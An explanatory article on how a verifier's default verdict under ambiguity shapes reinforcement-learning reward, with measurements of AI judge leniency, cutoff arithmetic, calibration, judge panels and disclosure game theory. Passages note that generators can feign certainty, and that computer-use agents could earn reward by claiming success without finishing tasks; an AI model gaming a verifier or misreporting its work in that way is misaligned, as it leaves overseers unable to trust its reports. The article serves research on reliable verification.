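# How a Verifier's Default Verdict Under Ambiguity Shapes What Generators Learn

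## What is a verifier's default verdict?

Developers train many large language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The verifier is usually a program or another model, since a training run produces answers faster than people can read them. Often the verifier cannot determine whether an answer is right but must still return a score. The score it returns in these cases is its default verdict.

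The *generator* is the model being trained, and a *verifier* is anything that gives a verdict on its outputs. Some verifiers are plain programs, such as a rule that compares the final answer with a reference answer or a test suite that runs the generator's code. Others are models. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to score or accept another model's output. A *critic* describes the faults it finds in an output. A *reward model* is trained on preferences or labels to give an output a numerical score.

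A verifier with a *skeptical default* rejects an output unless something shows that it is right, so it risks rejecting good outputs (*false rejection*). A verifier with a *permissive default* accepts an output unless something shows that it is wrong, so it risks accepting bad ones (*false acceptance*).

Much of the literature uses other names for these errors, and uses them inconsistently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses "false positive" for a verifier rewarding a wrong response, which is a false acceptance. A critic looks for faults, so a false positive for a critic is a fault reported in good work, which is a false rejection. Anyone who compares a paper on judges with a paper on critics can easily get the direction of a result backwards.

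### From verdict to training

The usual recipe is group-relative reinforcement learning, which goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It has three steps.

1. The generator answers the same question several times (64 times in the original work).
2. The verifier scores each answer, often with just 1 for accept and 0 for reject.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the rest of the group and computes an "advantage":

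advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Only the score enters this formula, so a 0 that means "wrong" and a 0 that means "could not tell" discourage an answer equally. The formula compares scores only within a group of answers to the same question. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the generator learns nothing from that group, as Gupta and Joshi note. A default verdict therefore affects training only when it makes one answer score differently from another answer to the same question.

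### Why a verifier cannot tell

Sometimes the task itself makes the verdict unclear, because a question can have several right answers or be too vague to have one. *A²Search* (2025) handles the first case by giving the judge a list of reference answers, any of which counts as correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has separate grading rules for questions with one answer, questions with several, and ambiguous questions.

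The reference answer can also be missing, incomplete or wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public set, even after a first round of corrections. On a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, so the result of the audit also depended on its rule for doubtful cases.

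Some verifiers are too weak for the comparison they have to make. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a reference answer of "3 hours" and a response of "180 minutes", which a rule-based verifier may reject. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the responses one such rule marked wrong in a large math dataset were right. Most of these errors occurred because the response or the reference contained ordinary language. Such a rule rejects whatever it fails to match, without detecting any ambiguity, so it has a skeptical default whether or not anyone chose one.

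Finally, the output itself may be unclear to one verifier but not to another. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), a study of how language models handle probabilities, many responses implied an answer without stating it. Simple text-matching rules could not reliably extract these answers, but a judge could, and its verdicts matched human ones on 99 of 100 responses.

The generator can't control a vague question or a gap in the answer key, but it controls how it writes and can, to some extent, adapt to the format a weak verifier expects. Anything useful it learns from a skeptical default would therefore have to be about its writing or formatting.

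### Where the default sits

Few developers write down a default verdict under that name. More often it follows from some other choice, and the most visible of these is a numerical cut. Many judges return a probability that an answer is correct, and the developer picks the probability above which the answer passes. Suppose a judge scores seven answers to one question:

| Judge's probability | In truth | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.95 |
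|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | accept | accept |
| 0.96 | right | accept | accept |
| 0.80 | right | accept | reject (false rejection) |
| 0.75 | wrong | accept (false acceptance) | reject |
| 0.60 | right | accept | reject (false rejection) |
| 0.55 | wrong | accept (false acceptance) | reject |
| 0.30 | wrong | reject | reject |

The judge has the same information in both columns, and only the cutoff differs. A cutoff of 0.5 gives two false acceptances and no false rejections, while a cutoff of 0.95 gives two false rejections and no false acceptances.

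Under the advantage formula, the two cuts produce very different training signals. At the cut of 0.5, the group average is 6/7. Each of the six accepted answers, including the two wrong ones, gets a small advantage of about +0.41, and the rejected answer gets −2.45. At the cut of 0.95, the average is 2/7. The two answers that were easiest to confirm get a much larger advantage of +1.58, and the other five get −0.63, although two of them are right.

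The cut also changes how accurate the generator appears. Four of its seven answers are right, or 57%, but the verifier accepts 86% of the answers at the lower cut and 29% at the higher one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general relation. If θ is the generator's true accuracy, a the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one, the expected share of accepted answers is aθ + b(1 − θ). If the verifier accepts everything, the reported accuracy is 100% whatever the generator does.

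A strict cutoff makes some false rejections unavoidable. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, point out that if a share ρ of the answers is right and the verifier accepts only a smaller share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right answers, however accurate it is. In the example, A is 2/7 and ρ is 4/7, so the verifier must reject at least half of the right answers. A perfect judge that could accept only two answers would also have made two false rejections.

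Yue and Vance trained small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know", using judges of similar size as verifiers. With a probability cutoff of 0.5, one of these judges accepted 49% of the wrong answers from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B model and rejected 13% of the right ones. With a cutoff of 0.982, it accepted only 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 56% of the right ones, almost exactly the minimum the arithmetic requires. At about that cutoff, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it had given the answer a probability of 0.96.

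A developer can also state the default explicitly. The judge's prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* requires a "no" if there is any "inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, a response counts as incorrect if the judge can't find a final answer in it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) has its judge return "false" when it is unclear whether two answers are equivalent. These defaults are all skeptical. By contrast, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has its judge check answers against web search results and "use your best judgment" when the results are inconclusive, which leaves the default to whatever leaning the judge already has.

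These prompts come from evaluations, where a doubtful case makes a benchmark slightly less accurate. A developer who reuses one as a training reward also adopts its default verdict. Adding a third verdict does not remove the problem. The judge in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of *Humanity's Last Exam*, may answer "Uncertain", which works well enough for diagnosing a benchmark. In training, the developer would still have to turn "Uncertain" into a number or leave the answer out.

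Such instructions may have little effect. Yue and Vance told a judge to say yes only if the answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it". It then rejected 12.6% of Llama's correct answers, up from 11.2%, and still accepted 76% of all answers. Moving the cutoff had a much larger effect in their setup than rewording the prompt. The judge had only nine billion parameters, though, and a larger model might follow the instruction more closely.

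Other defaults are easy to miss because they are in the error handling. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) rewards code only if it passes every test within the time limit, so a slow program scores the same as a broken one. In *BV-Blend* (2026), a math answer that the checker cannot read earns 0, just like a wrong answer. Answers cut off by the length limit also need a default. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing them adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

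In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) argues for counting these cases separately. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran the rewrites through four common configurations of math checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One checker returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites because it crashed or could not read the input on the rest, but every verdict it returned was correct. Another always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected some rewrites. A training run that scores every failure as 0 treats both kinds of failure alike, although better parsing would fix the first and looser matching would fix the second.

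Programs have handled a *reference* answer they cannot read in at least three ways. Early code in Open R1, an open-source project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave full reward, a permissive default. In *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*, the GitHub user agulati18 objected that this inflated the reported results and proposed a neutral 0.5. An older version of the *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's software library for this kind of training, describes comparing the answers as plain text instead. In version 1.3.0, the library skips the example, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*.

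For group-relative training, the dispute between 1 and 0.5 matters less than it seems. All answers to a question share the same reference, so when the reference is unreadable, they all get the same score and their advantages are zero. The default still distorts the reported accuracy. An unreadable answer matters more for training, because other answers in the group may be readable, and the generator then learns to write like them.

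A critic's default may not appear in the code or the prompt. A critic produces a list of faults, and the output normally stands if the list is empty, whether the critic found the work sound or failed to understand it. This default is permissive and puts the burden of proof on the critic.

### What a generator might do about it

Under a skeptical default, a generator can earn more reward by making its work clearer, with a final answer that the verifier can find and steps that it can check. It can also withhold answers, if the scoring rates "I don't know" higher than a rejected answer, or feign certainty without changing the substance, if the verifier treats a confident tone as evidence. Any of these can raise the average score, so a developer cannot tell from the score alone which one the generator has learned.

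Whether a generator gains by abstaining depends on both the verifier's default and the reward for abstention. Yue and Vance give 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The seven-answer example shows the effect of the default under this scheme, assuming that the judge's errors fall at random. At the cut of 0.95, the judge accepts half of the right answers, so even a generator that is certain to be right averages 0.5 by answering, no more than by abstaining. At the cut of 0.5, the judge accepts two of the three wrong answers, so even a generator that is certain to be wrong averages 0.67 by answering and has no reason ever to abstain.

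Feigned certainty shows up as poor calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Measuring calibration also requires a default. *Humanity's Last Exam* asks models to state their confidence as a percentage. If a response doesn't include one, the judge records 100, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence counts as a fully confident mistake.

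## Which way do today's AI judges lean?

In most measurements, AI judges are too permissive, meaning they are more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. But some lean the other way, and two judges with nearly the same accuracy can lean in opposite directions. Describing a judge's leaning therefore takes two numbers, the share of good outputs it accepts and the share of bad outputs it accepts.

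### Measurements in both directions

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, mostly because it suggested something incorrect. Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy barely reflected this problem, because a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recognized 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest.

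In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar leaning in judges of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. They tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs, 43% of which human annotators had marked successful. The judges made three false acceptances for every false rejection, and the strongest judges made about two. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

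The judges seem to have relied mainly on the agent's own account of its work. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed and accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Varying which screenshots the judges saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. Because the agent writes the text about its thoughts and actions, it could earn reward in training by claiming success without finishing the task.

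The clearest case of skepticism comes from a smaller test. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models whether short descriptions of evidence supported a causal claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Chang describes as safety-tuned, rejected 60% of the 50 valid claims and accepted only 4% of the invalid ones. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on either kind. The 95% confidence interval for that 60% runs from about 45% to 74%, so the effect is large even at the low end. Chang suspects that safety training rewards refusal, but could not test this without access to the training data. Both models are old, and they answered questions directly instead of judging another model's output.

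*Youden's J* measures how well a judge tells good work from bad. It is the share of good outputs the judge accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0.

| Judge | What it checked | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most judges in Jain and colleagues | feedback on programs | over 96% | over 75% | under 0.25 |
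| Gemini 2.5 Pro | feedback on programs | 83.8% | 46.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | computer-use runs | 96.8% | 31.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | computer-use runs | 80.9% | 12.8% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | computer-use runs | 91.1% | 11.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | causal claims | 40% | 4% | 0.36 |

GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same runs and were about equally good at telling successful runs from failed ones. But GPT-4o accepted more than twice as many of the failed runs as Haiku did, and Haiku rejected about six times as many of the successful ones. Used as training rewards, they would teach a generator quite different behavior.

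In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found the same split among more recent models. Ten judges checked answers to 600 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* against the reference answers, averaging 96.5% accuracy with little difference between judges. On 124 items where nearly all judge configurations agreed, however, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. The labels came mostly from the judges' own consensus, so an "error" on these items means that a judge disagreed with the majority. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have favored the answers because a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote them.

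### Why the direction varies

Judges lean differently partly because they check different things. Comparing an answer with a reference is fairly easy, and errors are rare in either direction. Feedback on a program or a long computer session has no reference, so the judge must find any faults itself and will probably accept whatever it finds no fault with. For causal claims, the textbook response is doubt, because correlation often does not imply causation. Judges of code sometimes reject correct programs.

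Even on the same task, judges can lean in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while another judge did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 in one setup, but by only 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on 302 responses and found that four were too lenient and GPT-5.4 was slightly too strict.

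The company that built a judge is a poor guide to which way it leans. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback in one study, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge in another. The judge's training matters more. Sun and colleagues trained their own judges on nearly 100,000 examples, with a second stage focused on failed runs that look successful. The larger judge accepted 85.0% of successful runs and caught 86.2% of failed ones, so it had almost no leaning left.

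Difficulty makes a leaning more visible. On the full set of computer-use runs, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same accuracy, 87.4% and 87.8%. Sun and colleagues also tested them on 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the human annotators:

| Judge | Successful runs accepted, all → hard | Failed runs accepted, all → hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% → 43.0% | 12.1% → 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% → 81.4% | 18.2% → 50.0% |

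GPT-5 and Gemini both became much worse at telling success from failure on the hard runs, but GPT-5 rejected most of those runs and Gemini accepted most of them. The weakest judges in the study accepted nearly every failed hard run. Most benchmarks consist mainly of easy items, so their results are little help in predicting how a judge will rule when it can't tell whether a run succeeded.

Finally, the balance between false acceptances and false rejections depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a generator gets 50 of 100 answers right, the judge makes 15 false acceptances and 5 false rejections. If the generator gets 90 right, the same judge makes 3 false acceptances and 9 false rejections. A judge that looks lenient early in training can therefore make mostly false rejections later, even if its error rates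 stay the same. Those rates may also change, because a stronger generator's mistakes can be harder to spot.

### How wording moves the default

Longer instructions made the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study stricter. False acceptances made up 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a detailed prompt that included examples, although accuracy barely changed. Some of this shift may reflect a change in the standard, because the detailed prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer and to reject any response missing a required part. Asking the judges to reason more before giving a verdict affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

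Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, separated a strict tone from strict rules. They had models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and compared the marks with the average of two human graders. The two humans differed from each other by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. The researchers then added three sentences to the prompt:

- The opening sentence called the model a "HARSH teaching assistant".
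- Another told it to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work.
- The last was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With all three, 14 of 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had an average error of at least 8 points. Three of them gave nearly every student a zero.

The adjective "harsh" caused little of this. Replacing it with "strict", "rigorous" or "fair" while keeping the other two sentences changed the average error by only about 1 to 2 points in five models. Mistral-Small-24B still gave almost everyone zero, even with "fair" in the prompt. In another test, on three models, the opening sentence alone moved the error by less than 2 points. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B stop grading. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the sentence about minimum scores led to a larger error than the ban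 did, 15.6 points against 12.9.

The ban conflicted with the grading scheme, which awarded partial credit, and some models seem to have followed the ban in the score and the scheme in the explanation. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had explanations that listed partial credit. A generator trained on those scores would learn only from the zeros.

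Commercial models were more robust. On the same exam, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, in machine learning and with 1,038 students, the strict wording made ten of the open-weight models worse but seven better. Most models had been too generous on that exam under the neutral prompt, so the added severity partly offset their leniency. The same sentence can thus make one judge more accurate and another less so, and a developer needs labeled examples to know which has happened.

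These results fit Yue and Vance's finding that telling a judge to be certain barely changed its verdicts. A judge told only to be certain must still decide which cases are doubtful, whereas a ban on partial credit specifies which cases it covers and what the verdict should be.

### What a judge's probability means

Developers can also move the default by changing the cut, but a cut of 0.9 means little unless the judge is well calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for other values. Researchers measure this on answers whose correctness they already know, usually with one of two figures:

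- For the *expected calibration error*, they group the answers by the judge's probability and compare the average probability in each group with the share that is right. They then average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
- For the *Brier score*, they average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a 0.95 probability of being right, and 80 are right. The calibration gap is 0.15 and the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² ≈ 0.18. Lower is better for both. A developer who sets the cut at 0.9, hoping to accept at most 10% wrong answers, will accept all 100, including the 20 wrong ones, so a cut that looks skeptical is permissive in practice. With an underconfident judge, the same cut would reject many right answers.

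A well-calibrated judge can still be useless. If a generator is right 60% of the time, a judge that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its Youden's J is 0 at any threshold, because each threshold either accepts every answer (at 0.5, for example) or rejects every answer (at 0.7).

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that good calibration did not protect decision models from systematic errors. They tested eight of these models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When they rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, the typical model's accuracy in picking it fell from 99% to 42%. A generator in training can change its tone, so a judge's calibration on ordinary answers may not hold for the answers the generator learns to write.

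Cuts also complicate comparisons between judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that moving a judge's cut traces out a curve of possible results, and that the default setting is one arbitrary point on it. A judge that looks more sensitive than another at default settings may do worse at every matched setting. If a judge gives no usable probabilities, a developer can ask for a graded score and place the cut on that scale, although a coarse scale leaves few places to put it. This section's tables compare judges at their default settings, so they show how the judges behave as developers usually run them, not the best each could do.

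### Correcting a reported pass rate

If a developer knows a judge's two acceptance rates, the effect of its leaning on the overall pass rate can be removed. As before, the expected pass rate is p = aθ + b(1 − θ), where θ is the true accuracy and a and b are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

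θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, and it passes 60% of a generator's answers, the generator's corrected accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. The denominator, the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, is called Youden's J.

A stricter judge with 10% false acceptance and 30% false rejection has the same J of 0.6, but it reports very different pass rates for the same generator:

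| True accuracy | Pass rate, lenient judge | Pass rate, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 25% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 90% | 84% | 64% |

The lenient judge overstates the accuracy of generators below 75% and understates it for those above. Both judges understate differences in accuracy, so a 25-point gain appears as a 15-point gain, but their estimates agree after correction.

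In practice, people have to label a sample of answers to estimate a and b, which adds uncertainty. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in that sample, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a range of about 41% to 59% for the corrected 50%, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other answers. The uncertainty grows as J shrinks. For a judge that accepts 96% of good work and 75% of bad work, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected accuracy.

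The correction still works if the share of right answers changes, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Jain and colleagues made the same assumption when they estimated the error rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five generators, and reduced the largest error in estimated accuracy to 1.2%. The assumption is riskier during training, because the generator may learn to write answers on which the judge errs more often. The correction also applies only to the average, so it does not identify which individual verdicts were wrong, and the generator learns from those verdicts.

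### Items on which competent raters differ

All these error rates depend on each item having a right verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied what they call indeterminate tasks, where more than one verdict can be reasonable. An example is deciding whether a comment is toxic when that depends on the cultural context. When a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but may give only one answer, their choice works like a default verdict. People and AI judges may choose differently without either making a mistake.

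Suppose 40 of 100 items are open in this way, and human raters answer "yes" to all of them when forced to choose. Judge A gets all 60 clear items right but answers "no" to the open ones, so it agrees with the raters on 60% of the items. Judge B answers "yes" to the open items but gets 10 of the clear ones wrong, so it agrees on 90%. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will choose B, even though only B made real errors.

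Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" serves the same purpose if raters always use it when both answers are reasonable. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

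A judge's measured leaning therefore always depends on the labels. The computer-use study, for example, labeled a run a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer. Accepting such a run counted as a false acceptance, though some users would have been satisfied with the result.

Judges can also decline to choose. On 100 counterfactual claims in Chang's study, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time, even though many of the claims had a definite answer. In training, the developer would have to turn that answer, like the "Uncertain" verdict in *HLE-Verified*, into a number.

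### Why a panel can keep the leaning

Having several judges vote helps only under certain conditions. If three judges each accept 30% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts about 22%, but if each accepts 75%, the vote accepts about 84%. A majority vote therefore strengthens a leaning when most judges share it, even if their errors are independent. In the study of programming feedback, where most judges caught less than a quarter of the invalid items, a majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2%.

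Real judges' errors are not independent either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same Qwen3 judge several times and took the majority verdict. On one benchmark, the correlation between its errors was 0.94 to 0.97; a correlation of 1 would mean the votes were always right or wrong together. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different companies also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

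AI judges may be especially likely to share errors that one of them makes with high confidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a decision model called Jev on a health benchmark. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if the errors had been unrelated. On Jev's 12 most confident errors, they gave the same wrong verdict in 32 of 36 cases, compared with an expected 10.

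In the computer-use study, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but a vote could not identify which one. Panels work better when their members lean in different directions. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a scale, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%.

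A panel can also use a stricter voting rule. Jain and colleagues rejected any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid items and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, although they needed human labels to find the best number of votes. Requiring ten votes for "valid" is almost the same rule, but it did worse because it had a skeptical default, counting each missing verdict as a vote against the feedback. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because of formatting problems.

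## What does game theory predict about doubt as a default?

A verifier's default verdict matters in training because the generator can adapt to it. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists used it to derive a well-known prediction that if a buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves unproved, the seller will prove everything. In training, the generator corresponds to the seller and the verifier to the buyer.

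### Why silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by promising seven. If there is no label, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty.

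The argument is easier to follow with five levels of quality, all equally likely. The sender knows the level, can prove it at no cost or stay silent, and wants the highest possible rating. The reader wants the rating to be accurate. If every sender is silent at first, the reader's best guess is the average, 3, and the process runs from the top down:

| Levels still silent | Reader's best guess about a silent sender | Levels that gain by proving |
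|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A reader who assumes the worst from the start reaches the last row at once. Silence earns a 1, so anyone above level 1 has a reason to offer proof. If the reader always assumes the average, the process stops at the first row. Those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent and get a 3, which is more than they deserve, and those at level 3 gain nothing by offering proof.

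In his general proof, Grossman supposes that sellers of two different qualities make the same statement. The price would then reflect a mixture of the two qualities, so the better seller would earn more by proving the exact quality and would do so. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

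Most verifiers accept or reject instead of guessing a level. Suppose levels 3 to 5 deserve acceptance. Under a skeptical default, senders at these levels prove their quality and pass, while levels 1 and 2 fail whatever they do, so the reader makes no errors. Everyone passes under a permissive default without having to prove anything, including the 40% of senders at levels 1 and 2.

Hearing from a second interested party does not replace skepticism. According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), a sophisticated, well-informed reader may not need competing senders, while competition is generally not enough to protect a naive or badly informed one. Competition helps more when the senders' interests are strongly opposed.

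### Who pays when a condition fails

The prediction holds only if the sender has the evidence, can show it easily, and cannot fake it, and if the reader knows what the sender could have shown. When one of these conditions fails, a reader who assumes the worst penalizes some honest senders for reasons other than poor quality.

Suppose 80% of senders at each level have proof, and the rest cannot show that they have none. Of 100 senders, 20 are silent because they have no proof, and their average level is 3. Another 32, at levels 1 and 2, have proof but hide it. The reader's best guess about a silent sender's level is (20 × 3 + 32 × 1.5) / 52, or about 2.08. This reader would therefore rate a level-5 sender without proof at 2.08, while a reader who assumes the worst would rate the same sender at 1.

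If the verdict is either accept or reject, and 60 of the 100 senders deserve acceptance but 12 of those 60 have no proof, the skeptical default produces 12 false rejections and the permissive default produces 40 false acceptances. In general, if a share g of senders is good and a share p of the good senders can prove it, the skeptical default errs in g(1 − p) of all cases and the permissive one in 1 − g. As the share of good senders rises, a larger share of them must have proof for the skeptical default to make fewer errors than the permissive one. The required share is more than a third when 60% of senders are good, and more than about 89% when 90% are good.

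The effect is similar when proving lowers the sender's payoff. Suppose it lowers the payoff by 1.5 levels. A level-2 sender then gets 0.5 by proving and 1 by staying silent, so it stays silent and the reader rates it too low. In the extreme case, where proof costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products, Grossman finds that all sellers get the same price.

Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A seller may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but anyone can see later whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise compensation if it does. If the warranty offers full compensation, the buyer doesn't need to know the car's quality, and buyers suspect a seller who offers less. A developer can use the same remedy in training only if someone eventually learns whether the answer was right.

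If senders can forge proof, a level-1 sender can present the same evidence as a level-5 one. The reader must then either accept forgeries or discount genuine proof too. Grossman avoids this problem by considering only statements that a third party can easily check, such as a diamond's weight. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world is too vague to qualify.

The reader's own knowledge is the easiest condition to overlook. A buyer who doesn't know that a test exists cannot hold its absence against the seller. Milgrom concedes that the buyer in his model must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many data points. The seller then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the buyer can take in only three test results, a seller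 with ten equally good results looks the same as a seller with three good ones and seven bad ones.

### How much evidence the reader expects

If some senders have no proof, a reasonable reader's skepticism depends on how many the reader believes have it. In the five-level example, the reader's best guess about a silent sender changes as follows:

| Senders believed to have proof | Reader's guess about a silent sender |
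|---|---|
| 50% | 2.57 |
| 80% | 2.08 |
| 95% | 1.42 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proved a general version that covers senders with many kinds of evidence. Suppose a sender of type t could pass for type t′ by leaving something out, as a prosecutor with DNA evidence could pass for one without it. Belief f expects "more evidence" than belief g if, for every such pair,

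f(t) × g(t′) ≥ f(t′) × g(t)

This condition means that the reader with belief f considers the better-equipped type relatively more likely than the other reader does. Rappoport showed that, in the equilibrium that is best for the reader, this reader treats every sender at least as harshly as the other reader would, whatever the reader's preferences. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone.) The converse also holds if both readers consider the same types possible, so the condition describes exactly when one reader is more skeptical than another in this sense. A reader who only expects senders to have more evidence on average is not necessarily more skeptical.

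Rappoport connects the theorem to a "CSI effect" among jurors, named after the television series about forensic investigators. In a 2009 study by Shelton, Kim and Barak, jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. By contrast, a reader who thinks the sender is more likely to be the kind who always reveals everything becomes less skeptical of incomplete evidence.

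By analogy, a judge that expects a full derivation should be harsher on a bare answer than a judge that expects only a result, even if both spot errors equally well. This could partly explain why detailed grading instructions made the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study stricter.

### A reader who can check only one thing

A sensible reader who cannot check everything cannot avoid errors, even when the evidence is honest. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes an employer who wants to hire a worker only if the worker's average record in two previous jobs is good, but who has time to interview only one former employer. The worker knows both records and wants the job regardless.

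In the main example, the worker has two job records, each a number between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. The worker deserves the job if the records add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the worker says, checks one record and hires when it is at least 0.5, a quarter of the decisions are wrong.

The employer can do better by letting the worker choose the job to check and hiring if its record is at least some cut z, where z is 0.5 or more. Two kinds of error remain:

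- The employer wrongly rejects workers with two decent records, both below z, that add up to at least 1. On a square plot of all possible pairs of records, these workers fill a triangle with two sides of length 2z − 1 and an area of (2z − 1)²/2.
- The employer wrongly hires workers with one record above z and another so low that the sum is below 1. These workers fill two triangles with sides of length 1 − z and a combined area of (1 − z)².

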